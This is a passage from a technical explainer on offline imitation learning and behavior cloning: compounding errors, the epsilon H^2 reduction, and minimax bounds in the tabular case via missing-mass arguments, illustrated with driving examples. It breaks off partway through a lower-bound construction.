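# Imitation learning without interaction: what a learner can recover from demonstrations alone

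## The no-interaction setting: what the learner is given and what is measured

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from records of an expert acting. Like reinforcement learning, it deals with tasks where each choice affects the situations that follow. Unlike a reinforcement learner, which tries actions and receives a numerical reward for them, an imitation learner sees the expert's behavior and receives no reward. The approach suits tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to score. In its most restrictive form, the no-interaction setting, the learner must learn to act from a fixed set of recordings. It cannot ask the expert about situations missing from them, or try actions and observe the results. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly how far such a learner can fall short of the expert, and the answers depend heavily on the assumptions made about the task and the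 learner.

In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, for example, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) built a toy car with a camera that drives on a printed road mat about three meters across. A person drove it with a gamepad while software recorded the camera frame and the commanded steering and speed ten times a second. Forty-one sessions produced 19,206 frames. A neural network learned to predict the two commands from the frame, then drove the car itself. On three of the mat's four loops, it strayed an average of 6.1 cm from the ideal line, compared with 4.7 cm for the human demonstrations. It failed the fourth loop, which needs a left turn. This may well be because the recordings contained only 10 stretches of left turn, compared with 75 of right.

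### States, actions and policies

The standard model of such a task is the episodic Markov decision process. A state $s$ contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Whoever is in control picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P_t(s' \mid s, a)$. These probabilities are called the transitions, or dynamics. An episode starts in a state drawn from a distribution $\rho$ and lasts for $H$ decisions, where $H$ is the horizon. Each decision earns a reward $r_t(s, a)$, which most theoretical results assume is between 0 and 1.

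In the toy-car recording an episode is a session. The number of episodes, $N$, is 41, and $H$ is roughly 470, or 47 seconds of driving. (Strictly, a camera frame is only part of a state, since it does not show how fast the car is going. The basic theory sets this aside and lets the learner see everything the expert sees.)

In the theory, sample size is the number of episodes, which can be far smaller than the number of frames. For *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a scripted driver in the CARLA simulator recorded ten routes averaging 2,129 samples each. That is slightly more frames than the toy car's data contains, but here $N$ is 10 and $H$ is about 2,100. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that because frames from the same episode depend on one another, longer episodes do not in general lower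 the learner's rate of wrong predictions, even though each contains more labeled decisions.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy chooses one action in each state, as the scripted CARLA driver does. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, $\pi_t(a \mid s)$. The subscript $t$ allows the rule to change from step to step. A policy is stationary if it applies the same rule at every step. If the policy is nonstationary, a learner that sees the action chosen in a state at step 5 learns nothing about the choice in the same state at step 6. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $H$ steps, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic stationary policies and $|A|^{H|S|}$ deterministic nonstationary ones, so a learner that must allow for nonstationary policies has much more to learn.

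The value of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode, on average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy itself:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, $J(\pi)$ lies between 0 and $H$. Foster and colleagues use a more flexible convention in which the total reward lies between 0 and a number $R$. Setting $R = H$ gives the usual case, which they call dense rewards. A task with a single pass-or-fail mark at the end has $R = 1$, however long the episode, and counts as sparse. Many statements about "dependence on the horizon" change when $R$ does, so it helps to check which convention a theorem uses.

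### Who may know or ask what

The protocol comes from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The learner receives the states and actions from $N$ independent episodes of an expert following policy $\pi^*$. It does not see the rewards or know the transitions, and it must output a policy $\hat\pi$ without further access to the environment or the expert. The paper compares this setting with two less restrictive ones.

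| Setting | Expert episodes in advance | Knows transitions and starting distribution | Acts in the environment while learning | Questions the expert | Sees rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-interaction | $N$ | No | No | No | No |
| Known-transition | $N$ | Yes | No, but can simulate it | No | No |
| Active | None | No | For $N$ episodes | In each state it reaches | No |

The active learner starts without recordings but can do at least as well as the no-interaction learner, because it can follow the expert's answers at every step and so produce the same $N$ episodes for itself. It can also act on its own partly trained policy and ask what the expert would have done in the states it reaches, as in the algorithm DAgger. In the version of Rajaraman and colleagues, the expert gives its full set of action probabilities at the current state, while the online learner of Foster and colleagues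 gets only one action sampled from those probabilities.

The table leaves out a common combination, in which the learner may act in the environment but may not question the expert. Much of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations, works this way. Those methods fall outside the no-interaction setting, even though their expert data may be the same recordings.

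Researchers use different names for essentially the same protocol. Foster and colleagues call it offline imitation learning. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) do too in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, and they use "interactive" for the case where the learner queries the expert along its own path. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) call it the "non-interactive setting" in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The word "offline" can cause confusion with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses a fixed dataset, but one that normally includes rewards.

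### Suboptimality, and how to read a bound on it

The quantity to keep small is the suboptimality,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi),$$

the expert's value minus the learner's. Some authors call it regret. Its yardstick is the expert, and Foster and colleagues stress that the expert may be any policy at all, good or bad. A learner that copies a mediocre driver perfectly has suboptimality zero.

The suboptimality can also be negative. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving system that scores 95.3 on a standard benchmark where the human driver scores 94.8. That system learned by reinforcement in simulated traffic that responded to its actions, not from human trajectories. A no-interaction learner might beat its expert by luck, or because averaging over many recordings smooths out a few mistakes, but nothing in its data indicates whether a given departure from the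 expert is an improvement or a mistake.

Because the learner never sees the reward, a guarantee has to hold for every possible reward. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when the state includes the whole history of the episode and the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, the learner's largest possible suboptimality equals the total variation distance between its episodes and the expert's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of episodes. It is easy to see that the suboptimality can be this large, because a reward of 1 for episodes in the set where the probabilities differ most, and 0 for all others, produces a gap in value equal to that difference. Matching the expert's score under every such reward is therefore equivalent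 to reproducing the expert's distribution of behavior.

Theorems about the setting come as bounds on the suboptimality, usually averaged over the luck of which episodes ended up in the dataset. An upper bound is about a particular algorithm: on every problem in some class (a problem here being an environment plus an expert), the expected gap is at most so much. A lower bound is about all algorithms at once: whatever the algorithm, some problem in the class forces a gap of at least so much. That hard problem may differ from one algorithm to the next, so a lower bound need not exhibit a single environment that defeats everyone. When the two bounds agree up to a constant factor, they settle the minimax rate, the best guarantee available against the worst problem in the class:

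$$\min_{\text{algorithm}} \; \max_{\text{problem}} \; \Big( J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \Big).$$

In these results, $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor", so they show only how the gap scales. Halving the gap takes twice as many recordings if it shrinks like $1/N$, and four times as many if it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the gap behaves like $H^2/N$, doubling the episode length requires four times as many recordings to keep the gap the same, or twice as many to keep it the same fraction of the maximum reward $H$.

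Some lower bounds in the literature are narrower than they seem. Rajaraman and colleagues discuss a well-known example by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in which a learner that errs with a small probability at each step loses an amount that grows with the square of the horizon. On the same example, a learner that copies the expert reaches zero suboptimality after one recorded episode. The example proves that a given error rate can cause a large loss, but only a lower bound over all algorithms can show that a learner must make errors at that rate.

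### Behavior cloning

The obvious thing to do with the recordings is to treat them as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. This is behavior cloning, which *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for learning from demonstrations. The learner fixes a policy class $\Pi$, meaning the set of policies it is able to output (all the settings of a neural network's weights, for instance), and picks the member that fits best. Writing $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ for the state and action at step $t$ of episode $i$, the simplest version minimizes the 0-1 loss, the fraction of recorded decisions that the policy gets wrong:

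$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \frac{1}{NH} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_t(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}.$$

The version in everyday use minimizes the log loss, which grows as the policy gives less probability to what the expert did:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi_t(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}.$$

Suppose the expert reaches the same junction in four recordings and goes left in three of them. A policy that always goes left minimizes the 0-1 loss, while one that goes left with probability 3/4 minimizes the log loss. The log loss is infinite for a policy that never goes right, because the expert went right once. If the expert is deterministic and the set of states is countable, both losses lead the learner to copy the expert in every state that appears in the recordings. If the expert is stochastic, only the log loss recovers the expert's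 mixture of actions. Continuous actions need a different loss, such as the squared error on steering and speed that Couto and colleagues used.

Log loss has another reading, which explains why the method can do without the dynamics. The probability of a recorded episode under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho(s_1) \; \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) \; \prod_{t=1}^{H-1} P_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the middle factor depends on $\pi$, so the policy with the smallest log loss is the one that makes the recordings most probable. The unknown transitions do not affect the comparison.

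They drop out along with any information about states that the recordings never visit. If $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, all the policies that agree with the expert on the recorded states fit equally well, and the learner has to choose actions in the other states arbitrarily. The stochastic-expert algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues picks them uniformly at random. A neural network generalizes from similar states, which is usually better than random, but how much better depends on the network and the task.

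Most guarantees for restricted policy classes assume realizability, $\pi^* \in \Pi$, which means that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. This holds automatically when $\Pi$ contains every policy, but when the policy is a network, small design choices can break it. For example, a network that maps one camera frame to one steering angle cannot represent a driver who turns left at a junction on some laps and goes straight on others. Couto and colleagues addressed this by giving the network the intended maneuver as an extra input.

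Both losses average over states that the expert visited, while $J(\hat\pi)$ depends on the states that the learner visits once it is in control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and vehicles, warns that low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success in operation. When Couto and colleagues trained a larger network on real and simulated driving together, the version with the lowest prediction error on held-out data did not drive best, so they chose among versions by letting them drive in a simulator. This is sensible, but it requires interaction, which the no-interaction setting does not allow.

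### Where the setting occurs

Driving is the oldest well-known case. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) presented a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Papers still cite it as the origin of behavior cloning, though that first network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, and learning from a human driver was only planned. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported a version that learned from less than five minutes of human driving.

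A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so a network trained on that driving never sees how to get back there. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes Pomerleau's remedy, which was to shift each camera image sideways in software by up to 1.75 meters in either direction. This produced 14 extra views per image, and the software corrected the steering label for each. The corrected labels came from Pomerleau's knowledge of road geometry rather than from the driver, so the method already uses more information than the strict protocol allows.

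The recordings have since grown much larger. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses the nuPlan dataset, which holds over 1,300 hours of expert driving from four cities. *DriveZero* reports that most systems that map sensor input directly to driving still learn by imitating human logs.

In robotics, a person typically guides a robot arm through a task many times, and a network learns to reproduce the motions. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for such work, describes this approach as appealing in practice because nobody has to design a reward and the robot runs less risk than it would by exploring on its own. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can show but few could write as a formula.

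Supervised fine-tuning of language models is the same procedure under another name. The training data consists of prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce the responses. To see it as imitation, take the state to be the prompt plus the response so far, and the action to be the next token (a word or piece of a word). *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the standard objective for a prompt $x$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ as

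$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

averaged over the dataset, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This is the log loss from above, with the length of the response as the horizon. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) accordingly describes fine-tuning as akin to behavior cloning, and Rohatgi and colleagues extend the point to next-token prediction in general, with the "expert" being whatever process wrote the text.

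In language, unlike in driving, the learner knows the dynamics completely, because each action appends the chosen token to the text. Unlike the known-transition learner in the table above, however, it does not know the distribution of prompts. The fine-tuning objective uses knowledge of the dynamics only to keep track of the text so far, and the model trains on prefixes that the expert wrote, never on its own.

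## How small prediction errors compound over an episode

A behavior-cloning learner trains on states that the expert reached, but in use its own actions determine which states it faces. Imitation learning researchers commonly call this mismatch "distribution shift" or "covariate shift". *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018), a set of university lecture slides, also gives the name "exposure bias" and mentions a hypothesis that the mismatch causes some of the invented content in machine translations.

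In driving, a small steering error moves the car toward the edge of the road, where the camera shows views that the expert rarely or never saw. The network is less reliable on such views, so it is more likely to make a second error, which takes the car further out. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this as a feedback loop between the learner's actions and its inputs, and credits Pomerleau (1989) with first observing it.

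### Two distributions of states

Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits when it is in control, averaged over the $H$ steps of an episode. Let $\ell(s, \pi)$ be the policy's loss in state $s$, for instance its probability of choosing a different action from the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, contrast two objectives:

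$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s, \pi)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s, \pi)].$$

Behavior cloning optimizes the objective on the left. The expert's distribution $d_{\pi^*}$ doesn't depend on the learner, and the recordings are samples from it, so ordinary supervised learning applies. The objective on the right is closer to what matters when the policy is used, but $\pi$ appears in it twice, so changing the policy also changes the states on which the loss is evaluated. This makes the problem non-convex even if the loss is convex. Because the dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample from $d_\pi$ is to run the policy.

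A learner without interaction cannot do that. It can make its error small on the expert's states, and the question is how much this guarantees about its reward.

### The first mistake

Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action in the state the expert reaches at step $t$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the average of $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_H$ over new episodes by the expert. A behavior-cloning learner often makes no errors on the recorded episodes.

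If every mistake cost one step's reward and had no further consequences, the learner would lose about $\epsilon H$ per episode. The guarantee from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, is weaker by a factor of $H$. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, it reads

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\{H, \; \epsilon H^2\}.$$

Theorists call such a result a reduction, because it turns one problem (acting well) into another (predicting well) that existing methods can handle.

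Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal argument for the extra factor. Suppose that at each step the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ if it has made none so far, and that after its first mistake it is lost and earns nothing more. For the first mistake to come at step $t$, the learner must get $t-1$ steps right and then one wrong, which has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. It then loses the reward for step $t$ and all later steps, $H - t + 1$ units if the expert earns one unit per step. The expected loss is therefore

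$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon (1-\epsilon)^{t-1} (H - t + 1) \;=\; H - \sum_{t=1}^{H} (1-\epsilon)^t \;=\; H - \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\left(1 - (1-\epsilon)^H\right).$$

The middle expression is the easiest to interpret. The learner earns the unit at step $t$ only if it has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner predicts the expert's action correctly 99.9% of the time. The probability that it finishes the episode without a mistake is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90.5%. In the other 9.5% of episodes, the first mistake is about equally likely to occur at any step, and the learner loses 51 units on average. The expected loss over all episodes is about 4.9 units. This is 49 times the 0.1 units that the learner would lose if each mistake affected only one step, and about half of the theorem's bound of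 10.

The same calculation for other horizons, with $\epsilon$ still at 0.001, gives the following.

| Horizon $H$ | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected loss if the first mistake is fatal | Loss if each mistake costs one step | Bound $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 10 | 10,000 |

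Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by almost 90, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only 24, because most episodes already contain a mistake by then and the loss per episode is capped. The loss therefore grows roughly quadratically only when $\epsilon H$ is well below 1.

The bound has two factors of $H$ because a longer episode offers more chances to make a first mistake and has more reward to lose after one. The second factor disappears if the reward does not build up over the episode. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks that end in success or failure, such as a robot grasping an object, and obtains a bound of $\epsilon H$. As a share of the maximum reward, the two bounds are equal. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, both allow a loss of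 10%.

### The proof

The calculation above assumed a constant chance of error and a total loss after the first mistake. The theorem needs neither assumption. Sokolov's slides give the proof, which considers two cases at each step $t$, depending on whether the learner has already made a mistake.

Until its first mistake, the learner has taken exactly the actions that the expert would have taken, so it has been moving through the expert's states with the expert's probabilities. The first mistake must therefore happen in a state that the expert can reach, and the probability that it happens at step $i$ is at most $\epsilon_i$. The probability of some mistake by step $t$ is then at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, however the errors at different steps are related. If there has been no mistake, the learner and the expert earn the same reward at step $t$. If there has been one, the learner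 falls short by at most 1 at that step. Adding up over the episode gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \epsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{H} (H - i + 1)\,\epsilon_i \;\le\; H \sum_{i=1}^{H} \epsilon_i \;=\; \epsilon H^2.$$

The other half of the bound, $H$, holds because an episode has no more than $H$ units of reward to lose.

The third expression in this chain weights each step's error rate by the number of steps remaining. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expression equals $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$. In the example with 100 steps, this is 5.05, close to the 4.9 from the exact sum. The last inequality replaces every weight with $H$, as if all the errors came at the start, which accounts for the factor of about two between the worked example and the bound.

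The proof assumes that after a mistake, the rest of the episode goes as badly as possible. A real learner may do better, as when a car drifts a little and then steers back. But a low $\epsilon$ is no evidence that it will, because $\epsilon$ measures the learner's behavior only in states the expert visits.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version that also covers stochastic experts, for whom choosing a different action is not clearly an error. Their proof instead uses a chain of hybrid policies, each of which follows the expert up to some step and the learner from then on. Neighboring hybrids differ only at a single step $\tau$, where one follows the expert and the other follows the learner, and both reach that step by following the expert. Their values differ by at most $H - \tau + 1$ times the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's action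 probabilities at that step. Summing these bounds along the chain, from the pure expert to the pure learner, gives $\epsilon H^2$ again, where $\epsilon$ is now the average distance.

### A problem where the bound is exact

Ross and Bagnell showed that a more careful proof could not replace $\epsilon H^2$ with something smaller. Their example, which Sokolov's slides reproduce, has three states and two actions. Every episode starts in $s_0$. The expert chooses $a_1$ there, moves to $s_1$, and chooses $a_2$ in $s_1$ for the remaining $H - 1$ steps. It never visits $s_2$, but would choose $a_1$ there.

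The learner in this example chooses $a_2$ everywhere except in $s_0$, where it correctly chooses $a_1$ with probability $1 - \epsilon H$ (this requires $\epsilon \le 1/H$). The expert spends a fraction $1/H$ of its time in $s_0$, where the learner errs with probability $\epsilon H$, and the rest in $s_1$, where the learner is always right. The learner's average error rate on the expert's states is therefore exactly $\epsilon$. Its wrong choice in $s_2$ doesn't affect this rate, because the expert never visits $s_2$.

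When the learner is in control, a wrong first action takes it to $s_2$, and it loses one unit at each of the $H$ steps, including the first. This happens with probability $\epsilon H$, so the expected loss is $\epsilon H \times H = \epsilon H^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner loses all 100 units in one episode out of ten, so its average loss is 10 units per episode. Its error rate is 0.1% on the expert's states and 10% on its own.

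Errors concentrated at the first step are a special case, but quadratic growth does not depend on them. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program labels a sequence with 0s and 1s and uses the previous label as an input. In the simplified form in Sokolov's slides, all the true labels in a sequence are the same, so the right rule is to repeat the previous label, and the learned rule fails to do so with probability $\epsilon$. During training the previous label is always correct, and the error rate is $\epsilon$. In use, the program repeats a wrong label until another slip happens to put it right. After $t$ steps its label is wrong with probability

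$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^t\right).$$

Over the sequence, this adds up to roughly $\epsilon H^2/2$ wrong labels when $\epsilon H$ is small, or 4.7 with the numbers used above. Unlike the learner in $s_2$, the program can recover, but only by accident. On a very long sequence, it ends up wrong about half the time, as it would be if it guessed.

### What the example does not settle

Ross and Bagnell took the quadratic bound as a reason to involve the expert during training, and proposed two algorithms that shift control gradually from the expert to the learned policy. But their example does not show that a learner without such help must incur quadratic loss. As mentioned earlier, Rajaraman and colleagues object that behavior cloning solves the example after a single demonstration.

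This works because every expert episode passes through both $s_0$ and $s_1$, so one recording shows the right action in each. A learner that copies these actions goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and stays there. It never reaches $s_2$, so its policy there does not matter, and its error rate and suboptimality are both zero. Sokolov remarks that behavior cloning could have produced the flawed learner, since its error rate is only $\epsilon$. That seems right only if something prevents a perfect fit, such as a policy class that lacks the expert's policy or training that stops too early. Otherwise, the learner would copy the right action for $s_0$ from its data.

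Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, point out that the number of episodes $N$ does not appear in the reduction. The loss a learner cannot avoid after seeing $N$ episodes depends on the answers to two further questions.

One question is how small $\epsilon$ can be after $N$ episodes. The reduction takes $\epsilon$ as given, but it depends on the amount of data, the number of states and the policy class. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 1% of the maximum reward only if $\epsilon H$ is no more than 0.01. In an episode of 2,100 decisions, about as long as the CARLA driving routes described earlier, that allows one error in 210,000 decisions (treating the driving commands as discrete choices). Ten such episodes contain only 21,000 decisions. Even if all ten were held out for testing, a policy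 with ten times the permitted error rate would make one mistake on average, and could easily make none. A test on this much data therefore could not confirm that the error is small enough, so a useful guarantee has to come from a theorem about how fast the error falls with $N$. The achievable $\epsilon$ may also depend on $H$, in which case the suboptimality would not grow as $H^2$ even if the reduction were exact.

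Two policies with the same $\epsilon$ can behave very differently after a mistake, so an algorithm that reliably found the one that recovers would beat the $H^2$ bound. Measuring error over whole episodes instead of single steps can also remove a factor of $H$ under some conditions. But in the basic case of countable states and a separate rule for each step, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is some problem where, with the number of episodes fixed, the loss grows as $H^2$ until it reaches its maximum, which is of order $H$.

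## The best possible guarantee when states can be counted

The smallest loss a learner can guarantee after $N$ episodes is easiest to work out in the tabular case, where there are finitely many states and actions and the learner can keep a table. The expert may follow a different rule at each of the $H$ steps, so the table needs one entry for every combination of a state and a step, $|S|H$ in all, and one entry gives no information about any other. For deterministic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues determined the smallest guaranteed loss up to a constant factor. Copying the recordings leads to a loss of at most about $|S|H^2/N$ on every problem, and every algorithm loses about that much on some problem.

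### Copying what the recordings contain

At each step $t$, some states appear in at least one recording and others in none. In a state that appears, the learner takes the recorded action. (The expert is deterministic, so the recordings cannot conflict.) In the remaining states it may do anything. Let $p_t(s)$ be the probability that the expert is in state $s$ at step $t$. The learner can only disagree with the expert in states that no recording visited at that step, so its error rate there satisfies

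$$\epsilon_t \;\le\; \sum_{s \text{ unseen at step } t} p_t(s).$$

Statisticians call the sum on the right the missing mass, which is the total probability of the outcomes that a sample does not contain. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give fish in a pond and words in a language as other examples.

A state with probability $p$ is absent from all $N$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^N$, because the episodes are independent of one another. On average over datasets, the missing mass is therefore

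$$\sum_{s} p_t(s)\,\bigl(1-p_t(s)\bigr)^N.$$

This sum gets almost nothing from common states, which nearly always appear in some recording, or from extremely rare ones, whose probabilities are so small. The term $p(1-p)^N$ is largest at $p = 1/(N+1)$, for a state that turns up about once in the dataset, and is at most $4/(9N)$. The sum has $|S|$ such terms, so the expected missing mass is at most $\tfrac{4}{9}|S|/N$. Berend and Kontorovich prove the bound with a slightly smaller constant, $1/e \approx 0.37$ in place of $4/9 \approx 0.44$.

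The same bound holds at every step, so it also holds for the average error rate $\epsilon$. Ross and Bagnell's reduction, which multiplies the error rate by $H^2$, then gives

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\le\; \min\left\{H,\; \frac{4}{9}\,\frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\}.$$

With 100 states, 50 steps and 10,000 recorded episodes, the expected error rate is at most 0.0044, and the expected loss is at most $0.0044 \times 2{,}500$, or about 11 of the 50 available units of reward. Using the smaller constant, and accounting for the fact that a mistake at step $t$ can only affect the steps from $t$ on, lowers this bound to 4.7 units. Under the simple formula, guaranteeing an expected loss of no more than half a unit, or 1% of the available reward, requires about 222,000 episodes.

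These numbers may look pessimistic because the guarantee has to cover experts that spend nearly all their time in one state and visit each of the other 99 about once in 10,000 episodes. Berend and Kontorovich show that this pattern makes the expected missing mass largest when there are clearly more samples than states. The 10,000 episodes contain 500,000 decisions, an average of 100 for each of the 5,000 entries in the table. If the expert visited all the states equally often, the missing mass would be $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$.

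The bound does not depend on the number of actions, because one recording of a state shows the right action, however many wrong ones there are. For comparison, Rajaraman and colleagues cite FAIL, an algorithm by Sun and colleagues (2019) for learners that see the expert's states but not its actions. Its guarantee is of order $\sqrt{|S||A|H^5/N}$, ignoring logarithms. The two results concern different problems, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some idea of how much the action labels help.

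An average over datasets can hide some unlucky ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rajaraman and colleagues show, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N} + \frac{\sqrt{|S|}\,H^2\log(H/\delta)}{N}.$$

The additional term grows more slowly with the number of states, but with the constants from the proof, 50 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, it is the larger of the two terms until there are about 2,200 states. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) gives a newer high-probability bound on the missing mass.

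A learner can also estimate the missing mass from its recordings. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of outcomes that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size. If 36 states each appear in exactly one of 10,000 recordings at step 20, the estimated missing mass at that step is 0.0036. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. From it the learner knows roughly how often the expert's path will lead to unfamiliar states, but not what to do in them.

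### Experts that choose at random

When the expert is stochastic, one visit to a state is no longer enough to fill in its table entry, because the learner has to estimate a probability for each action. The previous section mentioned a version of the reduction for this case, in which $\epsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the expert's action probabilities and the learner's.

The trouble with that route is that this distance shrinks slowly. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss*, study how well anyone can estimate a distribution from $n$ samples. Their results imply that, for the hardest distribution over $|A|$ actions and large $n$, even the best estimator is off by about

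$$\sqrt{\frac{|A|-1}{2\pi n}}$$

in total variation distance, on average. Suppose there is only one state, with 10 actions, 50 steps and 10,000 episodes. The distance is then about 0.012, and multiplying by $H^2$ gives a loss of up to 30 of the 50 units. For a deterministic expert with one state, a single recording would leave no loss at all.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that this large difference comes from the method of proof. Suppose there is one state, one step and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1, the second earns nothing, and the expert chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. After 100 recordings, a learner may have seen the rewarded action 46 times. If it copies that frequency, it earns 0.46 on average, compared with the expert's 0.5. But it is just as likely to have seen the action 54 times, in which case it beats the expert by 0.04. The total variation distance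 averages about 0.04, while the average loss over all datasets is zero.

The algorithm they analyze is MIMIC-EMP, which is behavior cloning with the log loss over all possible policies. As described earlier, this means reproducing the expert's recorded mixture of actions and, in states that the recordings lack, picking an action uniformly at random. Its guarantee again does not depend on the number of actions:

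$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{H,\; \frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N}\right\}.$$

Extending the coin example to long episodes takes some care because an action in a recording influences which states appear later in the same recording, so the frequencies at different steps are not independent. The proof handles this dependence with a coupling, which generates two random processes from the same random draws so that one can compare them draw by draw.

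We can imagine that before any recording, the expert prepares an endless list of actions for every state and step, each drawn independently from the expert's action probabilities at that state and step. Whenever a recording reaches that state at that step, the expert takes the next unused action on the list. The dataset has the same distribution as if the expert had chosen each action during the recording. Four policies can use these lists in different ways.

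| Policy | In states the recordings contain | In other states |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-EMP | A random pick from the recorded actions | Uniformly random |
| First-action policy | The first action on the list | Uniformly random |
| Oracle policy | The first action on the list | The first action on the list |
| Expert | A new draw | A new draw |

MIMIC-EMP and the first-action policy have the same value on average over datasets. The recorded actions in an entry are independent draws from one distribution, so on average it doesn't matter which of them the learner uses. The formal proof is by induction from the last step back to the first. The oracle policy, which no real learner could follow, has the same average value as the expert, because it uses each list at most once per episode and the first item on a list is a draw from the expert's distribution. This argument requires a separate list for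 each step. With only one list per state, the oracle would repeat the same action every time an episode returned to that state, whereas the expert would draw again.

That leaves the difference between the first-action policy and the oracle. They behave identically until they enter a state that is not in the recordings, and after that the loss is at most $H$. So the expected loss of MIMIC-EMP is at most $H$ times the probability that the oracle enters such a state during an episode.

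The calculation for a deterministic expert multiplied two probabilities to get $p(1-p)^N$. That is not valid here, because the oracle and the dataset depend on the same lists. But the probability that two events both happen is never more than the smaller of their separate probabilities, and $\min\{p, (1-p)^N\}$ is at most about $(\log N)/N$. Summing this over $|S|$ states and $H$ steps, and multiplying by the $H$ units that can be lost, gives the theorem.

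The logarithm matters in practice. With 100 states, 50 steps and 10,000 episodes, $|S|H^2 (\log N)/N$ is 230 units, which exceeds the 50 units available, so the theorem guarantees nothing with fewer than about 55,000 episodes. The guarantee also covers only the average over datasets. On a single dataset the loss can be of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, as in the coin example.

### A problem where every learner loses

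A cleverer algorithm than copying might do better than $|S|H^2/N$. To rule this out, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a family of problems that is hard for any algorithm. The construction needs at least three states and two actions.

1. One of the states, $b$, is bad. Of the others, $|S|-2$ are rare, with probability $1/(N+1)$ each, and one common state has all the remaining probability. Every episode starts with a draw from this distribution, which never produces $b$.
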